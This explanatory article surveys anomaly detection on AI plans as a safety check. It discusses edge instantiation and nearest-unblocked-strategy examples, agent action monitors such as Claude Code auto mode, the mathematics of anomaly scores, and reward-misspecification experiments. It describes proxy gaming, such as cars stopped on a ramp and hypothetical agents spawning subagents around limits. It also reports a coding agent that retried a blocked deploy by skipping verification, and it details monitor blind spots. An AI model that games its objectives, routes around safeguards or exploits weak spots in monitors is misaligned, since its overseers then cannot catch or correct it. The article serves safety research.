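# Detecting anomalous plans before execution as a safeguard against extreme solutions

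## What is plan anomaly detection, and what is it meant to catch?

Plan anomaly detection is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that choose their own plans. Before the system acts, a detector compares its plan with a reference set of plans or behaviour that people consider normal, and computes an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the plan is. Plans with high scores are blocked or sent to a person for review, and the rest go ahead.

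Planners, or optimizers, search over candidate plans and pick one that scores highly on an objective. This objective is almost always a proxy, written by a person or learned by a model, that only approximates what people want. A weak planner with a proxy objective usually just performs poorly. The safeguard is meant to catch cases where a capable planner finds a plan that scores very well but looks nothing like what its designers had in mind.

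### The cauldron

*Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, argues that strong search normally produces extreme solutions. Yudkowsky thinks that for most goals anyone might formalize, the top-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, where people see it as a bizarre instance of the goal or as no instance at all.

His example borrows from the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the fault is in the objective, which increases with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

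Forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material does not solve the problem, because the agent can build subagents while moving less than that, and the subagents can build further agents that flood the workplace again. Capping the goal, so that it is worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, also fails. A planner that is unsure how things will turn out maximizes its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Pouring in four buckets might give 99.9%. Building a crowd of subagents to refill the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water, might give 99.99%, so the planner builds them. *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an abridged transcript of a Stanford talk in which Yudkowsky made the same point. He argued that a goal worth 1 or 0 does not imply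 a finite amount of effort, because some further action can always raise the probability slightly.

Telling the planner to accept any plan that is good enough does not clearly help either, since flooding the room is also good enough. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The system would accept a plan to make as many paperclips as is physically possible if that were the first plan it considered.

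The winning plan is so strange because the objective depends on only some of the variables. Taylor and her co-authors quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that in such cases an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, Yudkowsky criticized an early proposal to give an AI the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible. If the AI has a quantity of matter M and each face uses an amount s, it can make M/s faces. The goal doesn't restrict s, so the planner makes s as small as it can and turns everything within reach into molecular smileys. A smile picked at random from everything that counts as one might or might not be odd, but maximizing the number of faces predictably favors the smallest ones.

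If proxy failures tend to involve some feature of the world moving far outside its usual range, a detector with a good record of the usual ranges could in principle flag a failure even if nobody had predicted which feature it would be.

### Why banning the bad plan is not enough

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names and describes the way the 50-kilogram limit failed. (Arbital was a wiki for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI alignment material.) A planner ranks X first, and its designers add a penalty P that they believe covers everything wrong with X. The next-best plan may well be an X′ that resembles X as closely as possible without triggering P, because whatever made X score well makes X′ score well too. In the cauldron case, X was moving the water, P was the weight limit, and X′ was having subagents move it. If subagents were banned, the planner could presumably still hire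 people with buckets.

In a longer example from the entry, an AI has the goal of making humans happy. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for heroin. As the AI grows more capable, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that nobody has listed, then to using an external machine to administer the drug, then to paying humans to do it, then to an advertising campaign. After some of these patches, the AI goes back to telling jokes and taking out the garbage until its range of options widens again. Good behavior after a patch is therefore poor evidence that the patch solved the problem.

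The argument applies only if the planner's search can find a similar plan once the first is ruled out, and the domain is too rich for anyone to list the neighbours of X. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe works because a person can check all the other squares. The argument also depends on the lack of an exact test for what people value. Chess programs have an exact test for winning, so their designers don't need endless patches. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that designs of the form "maximize this, except for these bad cases" look doomed, so he did not expect people to build them. Yudkowsky answered that advanced systems will probably take the maximum of something over a rich space anyway.

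Present-day coding agents are not maximizers of that kind, but they can show milder versions of the pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety check on the company's coding agent, includes a case in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification.

### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

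Yudkowsky proposed describing the good plans and treating all others with suspicion, rather than banning the bad ones and permitting the rest. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a number puzzle in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples beyond being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits equally well and admits far fewer numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" admits fewer still, but is slightly more complicated. A rule that lists only the four known members is the narrowest, but it isn't simple and could never admit a fifth. A conservative concept is a rule that stays simple while admitting as little as possible.

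In the burrito problem, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five good burritos and five other objects. None of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poison. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the negative examples may teach the AI to avoid that toxin but not ricin or radioactive iodine, the same problem as with the drug list. A conservative concept avoids this by staying close to the five good burritos, which happen not to be poisonous, so nobody has to think of every poison. The concept has to cover the burrito itself rather than its appearance to a camera, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce identical images.

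Taylor and colleagues illustrate the same problem with screwdrivers. A system trained on 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other things should make a fairly average screwdriver, not an extremely tiny one, even if tiny ones are cheaper. But if its concept of a screwdriver is too narrow, it won't be able to make any, because it can't duplicate a scanned example exactly. They thought good anomaly detection would usefully extend several existing methods for learning conservative concepts. They also admitted that it was unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the idea describes a single natural kind of thing.

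Conservative planning applies the same preference to means. A conservative planner would rather buy ingredients at a shop and cook them than build nanomachinery that assembles a burrito. In a video game where human players move on the ground, it would push a box across the room on the ground even if it could fly. Conservative planning is appealing partly as a backstop to impact measures, which penalize plans for changing too much in the world. If an impact measure had a loophole that allowed a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, the plan would still include steps, such as dismantling stars for paint, that resemble nothing anyone has approved. Yudkowsky also notes that some weird extremes have no especially large impact, so a limit on impact would not rule them out.

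Sometimes, though, the unusual plan is better. The nanomachine, for example, might have fewer side effects than any ordinary recipe. In this case, Arbital suggests that the system mark the critical step as non-conservative and ask the user to check it before executing the plan.

There are two designs, which are easy to confuse. A planner can search only for plans with few or no unusual steps, or it can search freely and have a check flag the unusual steps for review. Strictly speaking, only the second is plan anomaly detection. The restricted search doesn't need a reviewer, but it rules out every good plan that is unfamiliar, and it subjects the definition of "conservative" to the full strength of the search, which may find loopholes in it. Free search with flagging can still find good new plans, but its safety depends on the reviewer, and according to Arbital it has the usual problems of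 user checking.

### The pipeline

The planner proposes a plan, and the detector scores it and compares the score with a preset threshold. The plan runs if its score is below the threshold. Otherwise, the detector flags it, and a rule determines whether the plan goes to a reviewer or is stopped.

Developers of language-model agents have already built checks of this kind. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes in the task, the history so far and the proposed action, and returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. It returns BLOCK if the action's immediate hazard score reaches a first threshold. Otherwise, it returns HOLD if a combined score, which also counts the risk built up over earlier steps, reaches a second threshold. The system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) returns PROCEED, UPDATE or REFUSE. Its middle option, UPDATE, sends the plan back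 to the agent with written feedback for revision.

One such check, Claude Code's auto mode, is in wide use. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and has since become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A classifier judges each riskier action, such as a shell command or web request, before it runs. Harmless operations such as reading files skip the check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision passes to a person.

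These systems use labelled hazards and written criteria to estimate danger or whether the user authorized the action, so they are not anomaly detectors in the sense used here. They show that developers can put a check between proposal and execution with tolerable delay, but not what happens when the score measures unusualness instead. "Extreme", "rare" and "harmful" are different properties: an extreme plan pushes some feature of the world far beyond its normal range, a rare plan has few counterparts in the reference set, and a harmful plan leaves people worse off. An anomaly score measures rarity, so it is useful to the extent that rare plans are also extreme and harmful.

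The check can cover a whole plan before execution or each step just before it runs. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) scores complete multi-step plans against the task to detect plans that do not suit it and plans whose steps do not fit together. In one example, a plan for a telephone customer starts sensibly by checking roaming charges but later includes a search for new applications to download. Scoring the whole plan helps when the problem is the combination of steps. Lin et al. mention an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document. However, agents often decide their later steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones, in which case there is no complete plan to score. A step-by-step check can use those results if it keeps track of the history,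 as DreamGuard does.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach in between. Its detector examines the record of an agent's steps at fixed intervals. When it finds a fault, it halts the agent before the next step, returns to the state before the first bad step and lets the agent retry. This works well for a program that can restore its earlier state, but poorly for a step that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

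### Anomalies, false alarms and misses

Researchers use the vocabulary loosely. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses animals to distinguish anomalies from novelties. If horses are the normal cases, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, while a new breed of horse is a novelty because it comes from a new region of a normal category that is itself changing. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that people who look for novelties do not usually presume that they are erroneous or malicious, and treat them as material to learn from. In work on image classifiers, "out of distribution" often means that an input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. For plans, a broader sense is more useful, in which a plan is out of distribution if it came from a different process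 than the reference set did. An anomaly score alone cannot show whether a plan that nobody has tried before is an anomaly or a novelty.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless plan, or miss a dangerous plan by letting it through. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent show that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A fast first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the filter stops cut false alarms to 0.4%, from about 850 actions to about 40, but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the 17% is about nine cases and could easily have been several points higher or lower.

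Raising the threshold similarly reduces false alarms but increases misses. Advani used known anomalies to choose the threshold that best balanced catching them with not flagging good plans, though he notes that misses carry the greater operational risk. Lin and colleagues set theirs using only safe trajectories, which amounts to deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. Their approach seems more natural for extreme solutions, because there are no examples of plans that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't measure the rate of misses.

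Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal cases flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal case, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three anomalous plans score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomaly scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. A threshold of 0.65 misses one anomaly and raises no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three anomalies but raises one false alarm.

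An AUROC also depends on what the testers labelled as an anomaly. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, about a third of the anomalies are runs in which the agent completes its task but takes redundant steps, so a detector can score well there by spotting those steps.

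## How can the unusualness of a plan be measured?

A detector computes an anomaly score by comparing a new plan with the reference set, which it can do in at least five ways. It can measure how improbable the plan is under a model of normal plans, how far the planner's choices depart from those of a trusted policy (a way of acting that people have checked and found acceptable), how far the plan lies from normal plans in a neural network's internal representation, how badly a compressor trained on normal plans reconstructs it, or how much a group of models disagree about it. These scores can rank the same two plans in opposite orders. Most tests of them come from image classification, where researchers have large labelled collections of normal and abnormal cases, so applying the results to plans takes some guesswork.

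### Improbability under a model of normal plans

The most direct method fits a probability model p to the reference set and gives a plan x the score

s(x) = −log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit. A plan with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 scores 10. If a plan consists of steps a₁, …, aₙ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones, so its score is a sum:

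s(x) = Σₜ −log₂ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

A language model trained on normal plans gives a probability for each word or tool call. Perplexity, a common score for text, is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token.

The score reflects how rarely the model would produce exactly this plan, which differs from what people usually mean by "unusual". Suppose a plan has to create a file, and the model gives a million names equal probability. Every name scores about 20 bits, although none is odd. A designer can correct for this by subtracting the model's average score at that point (its entropy), which leaves zero for each name.

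### Totals, averages and maxima

The detector has to combine the scores of a plan's individual steps. For example, two plans might each have ten steps. In Plan A, every step has probability 0.5, as if the agent kept choosing between two equally common ways of doing a job. In Plan B, nine steps are routine, with probability 0.9 each, and one has probability 1/1,024.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
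| Total | 10 bits | 11.4 bits |
| Average per step | 1 bit | 1.14 bits |
| Largest single step | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The two plans have similar totals and averages but very different maximums. A threshold of 11 bits on the total would flag Plan B and pass Plan A, but it would also flag Plan A if that plan had two more coin-flip steps. Averaging removes the effect of length but creates a worse problem, because routine steps dilute the strange one. If Plan B had 90 more steps, each with probability 0.9, its average would fall to 0.25 bits, a quarter of Plan A's, even though it would still contain the step with probability 1/1,024.

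Scoring a plan by the maximum surprisal of any step can miss plans whose unusualness is spread across many steps. For example, if normal plans average 1 bit per step, a plan with 100 steps of 2 bits each totals about 100 bits more than a normal plan of the same length, but no single step stands out. Long plans also have more chances to include one rare step, so a fixed threshold on the maximum raises more false alarms as plans get longer.

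In Lin and colleagues' example of the leaked document, only the combination of steps was strange. Suppose half of all normal plans open a confidential file and half create a public link, but only one in 1,024 does both. A detector that scores each step on its own gives each of these steps 1 bit, and no way of combining the two scores will reveal the problem. A model that takes earlier steps into account gives the link a probability of 1/512 once the plan has opened the file, so that step scores 9 bits and the maximum step score works again. However, the model must have learned which steps go together. With 100 kinds of step there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a reference set of a few hundred plans will lack many harmless pairs as well as the dangerous one.

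Designers can also let the detector learn how to weight the parts. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a text detector that uses attention to pool a network's representations of individual tokens instead of simply averaging them. Trained without any abnormal examples, the detector had an average AUROC of 96.4% in a test on text summarization.

### Distance from a trusted policy

If the planner and a trusted policy both assign probabilities to the available actions, a detector can compare the two distributions, P for the planner and Q for the trusted policy. Two standard measures are the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance:

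JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)], where M = ½(P + Q)

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σₐ √(P(a)Q(a))).

Both are 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They stay finite even if the planner takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, which would make a plain log-probability infinite.

Measures such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance compare the probabilities that two policies assign to all actions, so they can mislead about a single action. Suppose the trusted policy picks between two acceptable actions by a fair coin flip, and the planner always picks the first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31 and the Hellinger distance is 0.54, even though the trusted policy takes that same action half the time. Now suppose the planner has a 1% chance of taking an action that the trusted policy never takes, and otherwise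 flips a fair coin between the same two actions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.005, and it is the same even when the planner takes the action that the trusted policy never takes.

The Hellinger distance also cannot exceed 1, which limits how much one very unlikely action can raise a plan's average. For a planner that commits to one action, the distance reduces to √(1 − √q), where q is the trusted policy's probability for that action. Each step of Plan A then scores 0.54. In Plan B, the nine routine steps score 0.23 and the strange one 0.98, for an average of 0.30, so the averaged distance ranks Plan A as stranger. An action with probability one in a million would score 0.9995, hardly more than the one with probability 1/1,024. Averaging the distance may be acceptable for comparing two policies over thousands of ordinary decisions, but it is a poor way to find a single disastrous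 step.

The trusted policy's probabilities must also be reliable in the situation where they are used. Unusual actions may lead a planner to states where nobody has checked the trusted policy. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about how a trusted person would act, at least represents its own uncertainty in those states.

### Distance and reconstruction error

Neural networks turn an input into a vector of numbers, called features, before they produce an output. A detector can use the features e(x) of a plan and measure how far they lie from the features of normal plans. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of normal cases:

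d(x) = min꜀ (e(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ꜀).

Here μ꜀ is the average feature vector of class c, such as refunds or bookings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary and which ones vary together. Suppose normal plans vary in length with a standard deviation of 5 steps, and in the number of outside parties they contact with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two features are uncorrelated, four extra steps add (4/5)² = 0.64 to the score, while four extra contacts add (4/0.5)² = 64. When features normally vary together, a plan that breaks the pattern also scores higher, such as a very long plan with hardly any tool calls.

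Scores of this kind are among the best available, but they still miss many anomalies. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a set of images designed to test detectors, Mahalanobis-type scores did best for six of eight networks. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, every configuration built on a conventionally trained classifier also accepted most of the abnormal ones.

Reconstruction error does without classes. An encoder E compresses a normal plan into a few numbers, a decoder D tries to rebuild it, and training reduces the error

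r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

The pair is meant to learn the regularities of normal plans and do badly on anything that lacks them, but it may learn more general regularities instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a related score on a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs mostly of objects and animals. It often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, although its training included none, and its error was useless for distinguishing them from normal pictures.

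### Disagreement among models

A designer can also train several models on the same reference set and measure how much they disagree. If model m predicts a distribution pₘ, for example over whether a reviewer would approve the plan, the disagreement is

I = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ),

where H is the entropy. Suppose two of four models are certain that the reviewer would approve, and the other two are certain that the reviewer would refuse. The average prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If all four models predict 50:50, the average is the same but the disagreement is 0. The formula thus separates a question that the data leave open from one that is a toss-up however much data the models have.

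Models can agree on an input even when it is unlike their training data. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found this with medical images in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested whether 16 scores could detect images that had them. One score used dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation, in which one network runs many times with random parts switched off. Disagreement among those runs gave AUROCs of 50% to 56%, where 50% is chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 73% to 77%. A ruler could make a network more confident in its diagnosis, probably because it resembled a pattern associated with that diagnosis in training.

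The ranking changed when the researchers tested the same methods on detecting wrong diagnoses. The network's ordinary confidence scored 62% to 66%, compared with 52% to 62% for the Mahalanobis distance. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score, because detecting unfamiliar images and detecting wrong diagnoses are different tasks.

### What counts as normal, and in what description

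None of these formulas determines what goes into the reference set, but that choice affects whether a plan counts as unusual. Deleting a database may be common among all plans at a web-hosting company but unheard of among plans for answering a billing question. A set of everything an agent has done includes its mistakes, while a set of plans that people approved will be smaller and may leave out useful things that nobody has tried.

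In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents. The benchmark counted memos as abnormal, but the training data that defined normal also included memos. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A log of agent plans could easily contain the same error. If an agent has already exploited a loophole a few dozen times and nobody noticed, the exploit is part of the data that defines normal.

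The size of the set matters as well. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, repeatedly resampled the reference set and recorded how much each score moved. For a simple distance score, the standard deviation of this movement is about

T ≈ σ/√n,

where n is the number of reference cases in the nearest class and σ is how widely that class spreads in the direction of the new case. Four times as many examples therefore halve the movement. If the score is s and the threshold t, the chance that a different reference set would have reversed the verdict is roughly Φ(−|s − t|/T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score 2 units from the threshold has about a 2% chance of reversal when T is 1, and about 16% when T is 2. In a set of skin-lesion images, the classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 examples, which at equal spread makes verdicts near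 the smallest class almost eight times less stable. Presumably a plan detector would be shakiest on legitimate tasks that come up rarely.

A plan's measured unusualness depends on how the plan is described, because a detector can only find something strange in what the description records. The description could be the plan's text, but a text score also responds to style, so a harmless plan in Portuguese may look stranger than a dangerous one in the usual format. Using the sequence of tool calls instead removes the style but may also remove the arguments, in which case a transfer of $50 looks the same as a transfer of $5 million. The description could also be the plan's predicted consequences. In the cauldron example, starting another program is an ordinary tool call at most software companies, but a prediction that several thousand programs will still be carrying water next week is clearly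 abnormal. Consequences seem the best description in principle for detecting extreme solutions, since "extreme" refers to features of the world. But they have to be predicted, and a model that learned to predict the outcomes of normal plans is likely to be least accurate on abnormal ones.

Too much detail can make a detector less useful. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed will typically rate any dog as 100 times more abnormal than any cat, which doesn't help if the goal is to detect other animals and objects. A better model would record only "dog" or "cat". Li and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a coarse description that keeps the differences people care about and ideally nothing else. They add that such a description may be hard to specify, even for someone who knows what they want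 to catch.

A single score also doesn't show what is unusual about a plan. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors separated normal images from abnormal ones well but gave heavily overlapping scores to quite different kinds of abnormal image. A reviewer who sees only a high score would have to work out the reason from the plan.

### The wrong-question objection

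Li and colleagues argue that the standard way of building these detectors is misconceived. They mainly criticize detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on normal classes. A distance in the classifier's features measures how much an input's representation differs from those of the training data. The maximum softmax probability, max꜀ p(c | x), is the classifier's confidence in its top label, so a low value indicates uncertainty about which known label fits. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues think that adjusting the formulas will not fix this.

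In one experiment, researchers trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was about 95% accurate, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had rewarded the network for telling cats from airplanes and trucks but not from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs almost entirely overlapped. The same could happen with plans. A network that learns to sort customer-service plans into refunds, bookings and complaints is not rewarded for representing whether a plan also copies the customer's card number to another server.

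Confidence can be high for abnormal inputs and low for normal ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Many normal ImageNet pictures show several objects, so a classifier reasonably has low confidence in any one label, and confidence scores separated these pictures from truly abnormal ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of abnormal images, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the abnormal ones. Li and colleagues found the problem in text as well, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another let through about 95% of the examples from a different dataset for the same task.

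Li and colleagues built an oracle to find out how much of the error a better formula could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both normal and abnormal images, which a real detector would never have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate normal from abnormal images on the harder sets. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, since no score can use a difference that the features don't contain. But the oracle measures only what a linear classifier can extract, so a more flexible one might do somewhat better.

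Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. The researchers used knowledge of the abnormal images to keep only the directions in feature space that best separated them from normal ones, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 best directions for one abnormal set made detection of two others considerably worse. This is a problem for plan anomaly detection, whose main attraction is that nobody has to predict which feature of the world a planner will push to an extreme. Even if the detector includes that feature, hundreds of irrelevant ones may obscure it.

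### Scale, ensembles and known outliers

Bigger networks help, and Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training on varied data generally improves detection, because the network learns distinctions that its final task doesn't require. But detection improved slowly in the hard case of telling ImageNet classes from similar-looking new ones. The largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had over 5% irreducible error by the oracle's measure, and the best practical score remained well below the oracle. A detector built on a large language model would benefit in the same way, perhaps more, since text about plans covers many of the distinctions that matter. Nobody has run the oracle test on plans in the works considered here, so the remaining error for plans is unknown.

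Ensembles can get worse at detecting strange inputs as they are trained on more normal data. With unlimited normal data, all the models converge on the same answer, so their disagreement can no longer flag the strange inputs that still occur. Li and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which stands in for an ensemble by keeping a distribution over the weights. They trained it to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added normal training data, it became worse at detecting other things and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

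Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels when given a known abnormal example. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look nothing like the photographs they used as outliers. It also cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in slightly changed conditions. Adding an explicit "other" class had similar limits. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "other", classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

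Later work suggests that the reported gains from known outliers are often inflated. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares two tests of the same detectors. In the usual test, the detector is trained and evaluated on different images from the same abnormal dataset. In the stricter one, the whole dataset is new to the detector. A linear detector trained on the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers (CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes) scored 94.5% on the usual test and 74.7% on the stricter one. A simple score that was not fitted to outliers reached 80.8%, so the extra training had made detection of new kinds of outliers worse. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm. A company that trains a plan detector on its past failures should expect excellent results on similar failures, but possibly worse results than a simple score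 would give on plans of a kind nobody has anticipated.

### Can likelihood answer the objection?

Li and colleagues argue that the objection also applies to models of the probability of normal plans, even though these don't use a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is abnormal depends on the ratio p(x | abnormal)/p(x | normal), and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of normal data gives −3 and 3 the same anomaly score, although abnormal values are nearly always positive. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly centred normal data far below 0 would give larger numbers higher anomaly scores across the whole range and reach 92%. In real image features, they also found that making the model of normal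 data less accurate steadily improved detection.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly defend the use of low density. They prove that if abnormal data are spread uniformly over the space, the numerator is constant, and ranking inputs by low normal density gives the best possible AUROC. The bell-curve example does not contradict this, because its abnormal data are not uniform. The defence therefore depends on whether uniformity is a sensible assumption. Uniformity depends on the units, since plans spread evenly over the number of buckets are not spread evenly over its logarithm. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes the general point that a change of coordinates can change which inputs have low density, even if the model is perfect, so designers have to build in prior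 knowledge. Uniformity also seems a bad fit for extreme solutions, because a planner picks them for their score and not at random.

Other researchers attribute the failures of likelihood to the use of raw pixels. Models of raw images respond mainly to low-level details such as colour and background, and can give higher probability to abnormal images than to normal ones. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, instead estimated likelihood from the features of pre-trained networks. With features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, the average AUROC was 93.2% over four sets of abnormal images. With features from MAE, also trained without labels, the same method scored 63.8%. Likelihood can therefore work well, but its success depends mostly on how the images are described. Li and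 colleagues found their conflict between accuracy and detection in features rather than pixels, so changing the description doesn't remove their objection in principle.

A more recent approach tests whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In high dimensions, an input can have high density and still be atypical. A point drawn from a standard bell curve in 10,000 dimensions will almost certainly lie about 100 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a model that converts normal data into this kind of random noise, then checks statistically whether a new input turns into the same kind of noise. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared this method with others on recordings of brain activity, without giving any of them abnormal examples in advance. Generative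 methods did substantially better than those built on classifiers, and the noise test did best. The study presents this result as support for Li and colleagues' criticism of classifiers.

The test that works on brain recordings less clearly answers Li and colleagues' criticism of generative models. They point out that typicality depends on which statistic the designer checks. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve is very atypical by its distance from the centre, which is 0 instead of about 100, but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates, which is 0 as expected. The test uses a statistic that is useful for brain recordings, and somebody would have to find the corresponding one for plans.

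Balachandran's experiments suggest that this choice matters a great deal. In 19 settings without the memo error, a linear classifier trained on labelled abnormal examples could find them in the detector's signals with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it. The signals contained the necessary information, but the detectors had no way to identify which part of it mattered. Detecting bad language-model outputs is similarly difficult. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that perplexity and Mahalanobis scores helped a conventional safety classifier catch more bad outputs overall, but on some test sets, including one on deceptive function calls, every method caught less than 20% of them.

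## Have these scores caught bad policies and faulty agent plans in tests?

Researchers have tested anomaly scores on planners much less often than on images. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test that is still among the closest to the safeguard's purpose. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The researchers trained agents on proxy rewards and kept a separate "true" reward to measure when the proxy and true rewards diverged.

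### Cars that never merge

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, when the agents switched to a different behavior.

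In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down. The proxy ignored how long any one person waited, and the agent pushed that waiting time to an extreme.

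The pandemic case is harder to judge. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed clear signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This is a failure under the true reward because the public may not accept restrictions without a visible outbreak, but someone who cared less about political cost might call it good planning.

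Checking that the proxy tracks the true reward would have revealed no problem in most cases, since the two were positively correlated even for fully trained agents. The only exception was the merging task with average speed as the proxy. Extrapolating from smaller agents would also have missed the abrupt changes. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed looking for policies that behave differently from a trusted policy.

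### Polynomaly

The Polynomaly benchmark has five subtasks of 10 to 23 policies each. One author labelled every policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards, and the benchmark excludes the ambiguous ones. Each subtask includes a trusted policy, a small or medium network that earned a reasonable true reward without exploiting the proxy reward.

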